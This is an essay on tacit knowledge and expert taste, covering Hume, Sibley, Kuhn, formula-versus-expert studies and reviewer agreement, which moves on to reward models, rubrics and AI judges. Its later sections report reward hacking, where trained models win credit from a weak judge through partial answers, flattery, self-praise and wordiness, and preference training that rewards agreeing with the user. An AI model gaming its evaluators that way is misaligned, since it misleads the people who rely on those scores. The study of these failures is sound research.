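English speakers say "a big red ball" and rarely "a red big ball", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A language model learns to follow the same order from the millions of sentences that use it. Whether this counts as tacit knowledge depends on the definition. One definition, from Martin Davies, requires a suitable structure inside the system that causes the right pattern of behaviour. The philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can meet this definition, though Davies himself denied that neural networks do.

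A machine still needs evidence of a skill to learn it. AlphaGo had an exact test of who had won, and language models have vast amounts of text in which people use grammar they cannot explain. Nobody had recorded the smells that warned the chemical plant operators of trouble, so a machine could not have learned from them.

### Too many conditions, or the wrong kind of description?

Cheng argues that experts cannot state some of their skills because the conditions involved are *continuously coupled*, meaning that the best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng rejects the explanation that the conditions are merely too numerous to list. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and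 so on. Cheng concludes that discrete IF–THEN rules could never capture such a skill, however many people wrote.

If the problem is quantity, better recording and faster computers should gradually overcome it, but they will never overcome a problem of structure.

But coupling alone does not make something impossible to write down. Polanyi's formula for balance couples speed, angle and radius in one line, and physicists describe many systems of interacting quantities with a few equations. Enough discrete rules can also approximate a smooth relationship to any desired accuracy. Cheng mentions seven conditions for Cook Ding's cut. If each could take ten values, a table covering every combination would have 10^7 entries. With a hundred values each, it would have 10^14. Coupling makes the list far longer because each condition needs a separate rule for every combination of the others. Cheng even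 allows that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every branch, so the obstacle is quantity after all.

Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that a set of readable rules that fully described a language model would amount to an expert system, and that no such set exists because expert systems are weaker than language models. But history shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker, not that every possible set of rules would be. And even if no set of rules could fully describe a language model, rules could still capture some of its valuable abilities, such as calculating a tax deduction correctly.

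A language model is already a written description of a sort, because it is a finite list of numbers with exact instructions for combining them. But reading out the numbers in a model with 100 billion of them, at one per second, would take over 3,000 years. A better explanation of such tacit skills may therefore be that they have no *short* description. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. The theorem does not establish how often or how badly the explanation will be wrong, so a page of criteria could still match an experienced editor's judgement on nearly every story.

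### Does collective knowledge require taking part?

Collins has long argued that people acquire collective knowledge by living in a community, and that machines lack it because they don't live in one. Language models complicate this claim because they learn from an enormous written record of many communities. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, goes further and calls them "dynamic instantiations" of collective human knowledge.

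Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, reply that much of what matters in science is never written down. Their main example is a professional-looking paper by a physics professor, which Collins sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. The physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and its hostility to relativity seemed out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small groups of experts, which language models cannot join.

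Several of these reasons leave written traces, including the author's publications and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the literature. They object that judging papers by familiarity would rule out every radical idea, whereas physicists considered some very unlikely claims by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, because they respected him. They did not test whether a model could separate the two kinds of paper.

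In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and the others goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. Asked what a contestant should do after an apocalypse, all 20 models recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted did consider it. They had excluded four other replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the original solution.

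Collins and Thorne conclude that models appear to get cleverer largely because people write down the answers to more problems. That is a lot to conclude from asking models that are now old a single question, which did not say what the contestant wanted. Some of their own evidence also counts against it. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version with glass doors, and it later succeeded, perhaps because people had discussed the puzzle online. But Collins then invented a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT solved that too, though Collins and Thorne admit they do not know how.

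Mathematics provides stronger counterevidence. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 people using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. No written discussion could have contained the answer. Collins and Thorne could reply that they expect machines to contribute to sciences with settled rules, but their claim would then apply mainly to fields where experts are still working out what counts as a good result.

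Even there, lack of access to conversation is not a permanent barrier. Collins himself classifies knowledge as relational if it is missing only because nobody recorded the discussion. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in a group of physicists to learn from what they say. They doubt that this would be enough without an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and they worry about how developers would control which conversations the model learned from. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) makes the more basic objection that Collins's evidence concerns people interacting and does not show that the group holds further knowledge of its own. If that is right, there may be nothing to learn beyond what a newcomer could pick up from enough interactions.

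Collins's claim holds up best where standards change. Developers can keep retraining a model as standards shift, but each new set of records will describe decisions people have already made. In disputed areas, those decisions help create the standard. When physicists disagreed about whether Weber's detector worked, they could not settle it by repeating the experiment, because they also disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition. They had to persuade one another, and a model that only predicted the outcome would not have contributed to it.

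## Is expert taste reliable?

*Taste* is the ability to tell better work from worse without applying a complete set of stated criteria. When nobody can write a goal down in full, the verdict of someone with good taste is the obvious substitute for a score. An editor's verdict on a story, for example, is useful only if it depends on the story rather than on which editor read it or when. Philosophers have asked what taste could be responding to, and psychologists have measured how well experts' judgments match each other and later outcomes.

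### Hume's wine cask

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) begins with two conflicting common opinions. One is that beauty exists only in the perceiver's mind, so nobody's taste can be wrong. The other is that some preferences are plainly absurd, such as ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

Hume's solution relies on a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted a cask of wine that was supposed to be excellent. Both called it good, but one reported a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The bystanders laughed at both, until somebody emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

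Although the pleasure was in the tasters, the traces of leather and iron were in the wine itself, and a finer palate could detect them. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask and found the key, but this would have been harder to prove. In criticism, the closest equivalent to the key is a general principle. The critic supports it with examples the doubter already admires, then applies it to the disputed work.

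Hume gives five conditions for a true judge. The judge needs practice in the particular art and delicacy, the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture. He must have compared many works, since someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting. He must be free of prejudice, including friendship or rivalry with the author, and have enough good sense to see whether the parts of a work serve its purpose. Hume takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste.

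This looks circular if the only way to identify good judges is to see whether they like good works. Hume replies that whether a critic has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about. That is reasonable for most of the qualities. A magazine can find out how much a reviewer has read and whether the reviewer knows the author. Delicacy is harder to check when there is nothing like the key at the bottom of the cask to confirm what the critic detected.

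Hume also accepts that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which preference is right.

### Sibley's vase

Hume thought that critics could discover general rules by observing what people have always enjoyed. The British philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no such rule could establish that a work has a quality like grace or delicacy.

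Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. Sibley argues that the delicacy depends on the colour and the curve, but that no list of such features is ever sufficient for it. He contrasts this with intelligence. No single achievement is necessary for being intelligent, but if someone has enough of them, such as mastering facts quickly, solving hard problems and playing chess well, nobody can deny that they are intelligent. A vase can have every feature typical of delicacy and still be insipid, and the colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. Rules can only establish that a work lacks an aesthetic quality. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish.

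Sibley then imagines a person who has no sensitivity and hides this by working out rules from observation. This person will often say the right thing, but a slight change in the object might make the calculation wrong at any time, and even the correct answers are guesses.

Ted Cohen and Peter Kivy, whose replies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) summarises, object to this account because anyone can tell a graceful line from an ungraceful one, so no special faculty is needed. Some qualities, such as elegance, also seem to follow from features that people can describe. Monroe Beardsley proposed that unity, intensity and complexity always make a work better. The encyclopedia points out that, even if intensity is always good, there is still no law about what makes a work intense.

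According to Jonker's *Aesthetic Realism and Metaphor* (2009), Roger Scruton objects that Sibley's view makes a word like "sad" ambiguous, with one set of criteria for people and an unrelated use for music. A critic who could pick out all the sad music without seeing any connection with sad people would not understand why anyone cared. Nick Zangwill answers that people can acquire the musical concept only through the ordinary one. Jonker finds that link too weak and concludes that calling a painting balanced describes its ordinary features from a human point of view.

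Sibley and most of his critics agree that two works cannot differ in grace unless they also differ in some ordinary feature. For anyone trying to write down a goal, this is the most useful point in the debate. Sibley's argument shows that a description never guarantees that a vase is delicate. It does not show how often a set of rules would give the right answer, and neither does the theorem that Cheng cites.

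### Kuhn's five criteria

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn names five standard criteria for choosing between scientific theories. A good theory is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new findings. Kuhn argues that these criteria guide the choice but don't settle it, because each is imprecise and they often conflict.

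His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and that of Copernicus. Neither was more accurate until Kepler revised the Copernican system, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stood still. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer could accept all five criteria and still reasonably choose either theory.

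The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the difficulty may go deeper. Suppose that three criteria rank three theories as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose three theories are ranked on three criteria. A may rank above B on two of them, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so a majority vote among the criteria picks no winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining such rankings fails at least one of a few modest requirements, for example that no single criterion should always decide the result. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* describes Okasha's argument and a reply by Michael Morreau, which Okasha accepted. Arrow's proof assumes that the theories could be ranked in any order on each criterion. In science they can't, because the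 facts fix some of the rankings. Einstein's theory of gravity has a broader scope than Newton's, for example, so it must rank higher on scope.

The same work suggests how scientists come to agree despite weighing the criteria differently. Sometimes one theory is better on every criterion, as Newton's physics was compared with that of Descartes's followers, so the weights don't affect which theory comes out ahead. Kuhn saw some value in disagreement, since a community whose members back different theories spreads its risks.

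Some critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to taste, meaning mere liking. He replied that saying you enjoyed a film reports a feeling nobody can dispute, whereas calling it a potboiler is a judgement you can be asked to give reasons for. Taste as Hume and Sibley discuss it is a judgement of this second kind, so experts can be wrong, and researchers can count how often they are.

### Formulas against experts

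In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared the forecasts of skilled people with those of a statistical formula, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas consistently matched or beat the people. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, other clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

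Later reviews have supported Meehl, though the margin is modest. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues surveyed 136 studies in psychology, medicine, forensics and finance. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the survey found an average advantage for statistical methods of 0.12 standard deviations. Statistical methods were substantially more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16%. The rest showed little difference, which still favours statistical methods where experts are expensive.

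The formulas did not even have to be good ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes described a university department that compared its admissions committee's ratings of graduate students with the ratings that teachers gave the same students a few years later. The correlation was 0.19, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no relationship. Dawes then took three facts about each student, namely their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the quality of their college. He put these on a common scale and added them up:

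score = tests + grades + college

This sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. A formula with weights fitted to past students did worse, at 0.38, because there were too few students to estimate the weights well. Random weights with the right sign averaged 0.39. The comparison covers only students the committee had admitted, which tends to lower all these correlations, but the committee still did worst.

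Dawes's explanation was that people are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. A committee member may weigh grades heavily on Monday and hardly at all on Tuesday, whereas a formula gives the same answer to the same facts. If inconsistency is the problem, a formula fitted to a judge's own past decisions should often beat that judge. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* collects studies that test this idea, and their results are mixed. In its medical examples, the formula's advantage over the judge ranges from 0.12, for psychologists rating how well patients control their impulses, to −0.17, for clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests. Some judges apparently use information that a simple sum misses.

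*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* warns that reviews in this field pool findings from professions as different as finance and medicine, which makes it hard to know how the findings apply to a particular decision. They are even harder to apply to stories, because all these studies needed an outcome, such as a parole violation, to show who was right, and no later event settles whether a story was worth reading. The formulas also used facts that people had already chosen and measured. An editor could follow Dawes's advice by marking voice, clarity and plot separately and adding up the marks, but someone with taste would still have to judge the voice.

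### When intuition deserves trust

Meehl's findings are hard to reconcile with the skill of chess masters. Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had enough practice, with adequate feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because people also feel confident about a coherent story that is false.

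Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, similar patterns recur in thousands of games, and a player usually learns within minutes or hours whether a move was a mistake. Firefighting meets them fairly well, because fires behave in ways that repeat and a commander soon sees whether the water is working. Klein found that experienced commanders rarely compared several plans. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one action, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work.

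Stock picking shows that feedback alone does not make expert judgement reliable. Fund managers see new prices every second, but other investors have already acted on most public information, so the remaining cues are poor predictors of which shares will beat the market. The managers' feedback is mostly noise, and they can learn false patterns from it as easily as skill.

Choosing research topics falls somewhere between these cases, because some of the judgments involved get feedback much sooner than others. A chemist who guesses that a reaction will fail finds out within days, and after a few hundred reactions those guesses may be quite reliable. A chemist who guesses that a topic will matter in ten years may learn the outcome of only a handful of such guesses in a whole career. Those outcomes also depend on funding, fashion and luck, and nobody learns what the abandoned topics would have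 produced. The same lack of feedback makes it hard to test the research taste of AI systems.

People may also acquire taste in ways other than trial and error. The writer Scott Young notes that Herbert Simon regarded the ability to find good problems as ordinary expertise, while Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels considered it distinct from solving them. They found that art students who were better at finding problems tended to be more successful later. Young suspects that people absorb much of their taste by watching a mentor react to good and bad work. If so, students can learn from far more cases than they could try themselves. But they learn what the mentor approves of, which is the right lesson only if the mentor's own taste is well founded.

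### How often reviewers agree

Where no outcome exists, researchers can at least check whether experts agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two reviewers who reject almost everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. The usual correction is a statistic called *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of papers. By chance they would both accept 4% and both reject 64%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5.

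Reviewers of scientific papers do much worse than this. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies that found a kappa of 0.17. At the same 20% acceptance rate, if one reviewer accepts a paper, the other accepts it about 34% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The paper also cites evidence that neither seniority nor experience as an editor makes reviewers more consistent.

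In one study, 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers sorted summaries of management research into four grades of quality. Kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, was between 0.03 and 0.05. The task was unusually hard because the summaries gave the research question and its theoretical background but no methods or results. Someone choosing a research topic is in a similar position, with no results to go on.

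The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested its whole selection process. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about 26% of them. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of its papers. Accepting papers at random at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%, so the kappa was roughly 0.26. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. In a repeat with 882 papers in 2021, the committees disagreed on about 23%, and rerunning the selection would have changed about half of the accepted papers.

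Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later counted the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of merit, but the pattern fits Sibley's view that it is easier to state what rules a quality out than what guarantees it.

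Written rules do not necessarily produce agreement. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, reports an experiment with food-safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county, who all apply the same health code. The experiment randomly assigned half of the inspectors to more than four months of peer review, in which pairs visited restaurants together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. Although both inspectors had seen the same conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time. Weekly meetings used these cases to work out guidance on the most troublesome parts of the code.

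Ho then compared about 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out working alone. Inspectors in the peer-review group recorded 17 to 19% more violations and appeared to differ less from one another. Ryle would have expected a code to need people who know how to apply it, and the experiment suggests that inspectors can teach one another how. But they could also talk each other into the same mistake, so greater agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy.

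### Adding up weak signals

A group can be reliable even when its members are not. If raters' errors are independent, the errors partly cancel when someone averages the ratings, while whatever the raters have in common remains. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from this common part. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

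With r = 0.2, close to the level of agreement among peer reviewers, the average score of three raters has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43. With twenty raters, it rises to 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. A magazine whose readers barely agree about any one story could therefore rank its submissions fairly consistently if twenty readers scored each one. At r = 0.04, roughly the level in the management study, even 21 raters would reach only about 0.47.

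The wine cask shows why averaging can help. A study of agreement would have marked both kinsmen as unreliable because they contradicted each other about the flaw, but each had noticed a different part of the key.

Gong and colleagues argue that academic fields work similarly, because thousands of inconsistent reviews add up over decades to a fairly stable ranking of journals. The record of these decisions is large enough to train AI models on. In their study, the experts' majority vote matched the grade of the journal that published the work 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But the journal grades came from other reviewers, so the match shows that experts partly share a standard and doesn't show whether that standard is good.

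Averaging cannot remove an error that the raters share. Suppose that 10% of the variation in readers' marks comes from the merit of the stories, 10% from a shared fondness for stories about writers, and 80% from independent error. The marks of any two readers then have a correlation of 0.2, and the average mark of twenty readers has a reliability of 0.83. But half of the agreement comes from the fondness for stories about writers, so the average has a correlation of only 0.65 with merit, and adding readers cannot raise it above 0.71. If merit accounted for the full 20% of shared variation, the correlation for twenty readers would be 0.91, but the agreement figures would be the same. A magazine therefore could not discover the bias by measuring agreement.

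A test for shared bias among experts would need readers who are unlikely to have the same bias. Hume used such readers as evidence when he noted that Homer, admired in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, was still admired in Paris and London despite every change of religion and government. Such a test can also overturn a judgement from Hume's own circle. Hume thought it too absurd to discuss whether John Bunyan equalled the essayist Joseph Addison, or whether Ogilby equalled Milton. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has many more readers than anything Addison wrote.

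## Turning human judgement into a training signal

Training a model by reward requires a score for every answer it produces, which can mean millions of scores. No person can read that many answers, so developers collect a limited amount of human judgement and use it to build a system that scores new ones. They can collect this judgement as choices between pairs of answers, written rubrics, records of past decisions or statements of principle.

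### Pairwise preferences

In the most common method, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. The usual formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives two stories equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its stories score higher.

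The result is a numerical version of Minsky's comparator and has the same limitation. Adding 10 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so no particular score means a story is good enough to print.

A reward model learns whatever influenced people's choices, including things they would not defend. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the person judging them, and people pick that one 55% of the time. The formula turns this slight preference into a 0.2-point bonus for agreement. The bonus rarely decides a comparison, but a model trained on this reward can earn it on almost every question, and agreeing is easier than giving a better answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that reward models also tend to pick up on length, formatting and the biases of the people who made the comparisons.

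Preference training may also make models too lenient as critics. Gong and colleagues had 11 leading models grade their summaries of management research. Six never used the lowest of the four grades, although it was correct for a quarter of the summaries. Gong and colleagues attribute this to preference training, which is plausible, but the result alone doesn't show the cause.

Disagreement between people causes a different problem. Suppose that 60% of readers always prefer a tightly plotted story and 40% always prefer a lyrical one. The formula gives the plotted story a lead of 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if every reader chose the plotted story six times out of ten. A model that maximises the score will write plotted stories every time, so the 40% of readers who prefer lyrical stories will never get one.

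A single score also cannot represent preferences that go round in a circle, as in Okasha's example of the three theories. If two-thirds of readers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, although readers split two to one. Developers can train a separate reward model for each group of readers, but they must decide which one to use.

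### Rubrics

A rubric states the reasons that a pairwise choice leaves out. Another language model, the *judge*, checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. A magazine might grade two stories like this:

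| Criterion | Weight | Formulaic story | Better story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator's voice is consistent | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The main character makes a difficult choice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The ending resolves the conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 6/6 = 1.0 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The better story leaves its conflict open on purpose, because the doubt makes the character's choice more troubling. Training on this rubric would push a model towards the formulaic story. Cutting the last weight to 0.1 would raise the better story's score to 0.98, but it would still score below the formulaic one, because the rubric has no item for what the better story does well.

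Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on questions in medicine and science, about 20,000 in each field. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric, which had 7.5 criteria on average. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is dangerous, so the reference answer is about 150. The rubric gave equal weight to applying the formula and to recommending the safe dose, and slightly less to explaining the difference.

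The researchers then trained a small model with these rubrics, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared it with a model trained on the same judge's direct marks out of ten. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of hard multiple-choice science questions.

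Those gains came from a variant in which the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall mark. The weighted sum did less well. Dawes had found the opposite with people, who chose good criteria but combined them worse than a simple sum did. The overall mark may have done better here because it lets the judge take account of something missing from the rubric.

The reference answers also contributed to the advantage. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, direct marks led to a score of 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference led to 32.0%, and those written with one led to 35.9%, about the same as the physicians' rubrics (34.8%).

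The HealthBench gains call for some caution, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the final evaluation. The trained model may have improved partly by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy.

### How closely an automatic judge matches experts

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic judge with experts on business questions that have no single right answer. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points. Two experts independently graded six models' answers to each question, using a general rubric and the checklist, and also ranked the answers by preference. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. The language model DeepSeek V4-Pro then did the same job.

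The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Ranking based on | Two experts | AI judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| General rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.34 means that two experts order 67% of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.47 means that the AI judge and the experts order about 74% the same way. The AI judge therefore agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other.

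Arnal and colleagues consider this an artefact, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. It gave the strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5, 4.54 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with their 3.04. But exaggeration alone cannot raise τ, which depends only on order. It seems more likely that the judge was more consistent than the experts. Each expert's ranking mixes a shared standard with personal views and random error, so both experts' errors affect a comparison between them. A consistent judge that follows only the shared standard can therefore match an expert better than a second expert does, even though it misses all the differences that the experts have good reasons for.

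The judge was less accurate about how good an answer was in absolute terms. It gave Mistral Large 27% of the checklist points, while the experts gave it 38%. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, so other judges may behave differently.

The study also found that Fable 5 reached the pass mark on 57% of the questions, while answers written by experts reached it on 92%. The true gap between models and people is probably smaller, because the experts answered only 33 questions and wrote for checklists they had drawn up themselves. They had also revised every question until an AI model's answer missed enough of the checklist.

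### Training against the judge

A judge that agrees with experts about ordinary answers may still fail once a model trains on its verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a panel of three stronger judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the criteria for medical answers. The researchers then trained a model on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and stopped every 25 steps to examine the criteria it had newly marked as met:

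exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

This rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept climbing, while the panel's scores levelled off. With a better training judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

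The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied a required point without stating it, and when it mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds flattery, self-praise and wordiness to the list of known exploits.

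A model can also exploit gaps in the rubric, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the better judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

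About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimisation reduces whatever valued qualities the proxy omits. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, though, and the panel's members are models too, which may undervalue long answers that a doctor would find useful.

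Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn the credit for "well-organized" every time under a fixed rubric, but only some of the time with dropout. The same shortened rubric applies to all the answers to a question at each step, so comparisons between them stay fair.

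In science, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way peaked at 67.5% according to a stronger judge, then fell to about 46%. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%, so dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together.

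Dropout cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. If the magazine sometimes ignored its criterion about endings, the two stories would tie when it did, but the better one would never win.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger judges. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the model has absorbed the rubric. In all four main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. But the panel also used the rubric, so the measure helps when the judge is poor but doesn't correct for flaws in the rubric itself.

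### Records of past decisions

An editor's archive of accepted and rejected stories contains many judgements that the editor never explained. Gong and colleagues used academic journals to test whether a model can learn from this kind of record. As in their test of experts, they used short summaries, or pitches, and based the correct grade on the journal's standing. In the field of management, they *fine-tuned* existing models, or trained them further, on 4,479 pitches and their grades. The models learned to grade a pitch without giving reasons. They then tested the models on 120 new pitches.

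| Evaluator | Pitches graded correctly |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Chance | 25% |

The best fine-tuned model was Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards. Across eight social sciences, the best result in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models were correct about 95% of the time on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident.

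Another model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, reached only 40.3% in management. Gong and colleagues conclude that examples convey this kind of judgement better than stated reasoning does. Polanyi would have expected this, but the researchers tried only one such training method in one field.

It is less clear that a journal's standing measures the quality of an idea, and Gong and colleagues call it a proxy. The journals' reviewers also saw the methods and results, which the pitches leave out, and researchers chose where to submit their papers. Journals may also favour particular subjects or styles, so a model could learn which topics appear where without learning which ideas are better. Gong and colleagues reject this explanation because models without the extra training scored near chance, but the labelled examples used in that training could teach superficial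 patterns as easily as deep ones.

A more informative test used much shorter pitches. The score of a fine-tuned version of the large model GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while that of GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the same family, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Apparently the large model had learned something more robust than the details of presentation that the small one relied on. Testing the models on journals absent from their training would help to show what it had learned.

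The standard also changes over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% and awarded the top grade about 50% too often, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. Gong and colleagues warn that such models may inherit the journals' bias towards cautious work.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts. The 48 experts supplied 384 ratings, or about three per pitch. Three votes spread over four grades often produce a tie, and the researchers excluded 31 of the 120 pitches for this reason. More votes might not have helped much, since the junior researchers supplied about 21 per pitch and did no better. The bigger difference was that the models had been trained on thousands of pitches with the correct grades attached, while each expert graded eight with no such practice. Kahneman and Klein would expect such feedback to matter, so a fairer test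 would first show the experts a few hundred graded examples.

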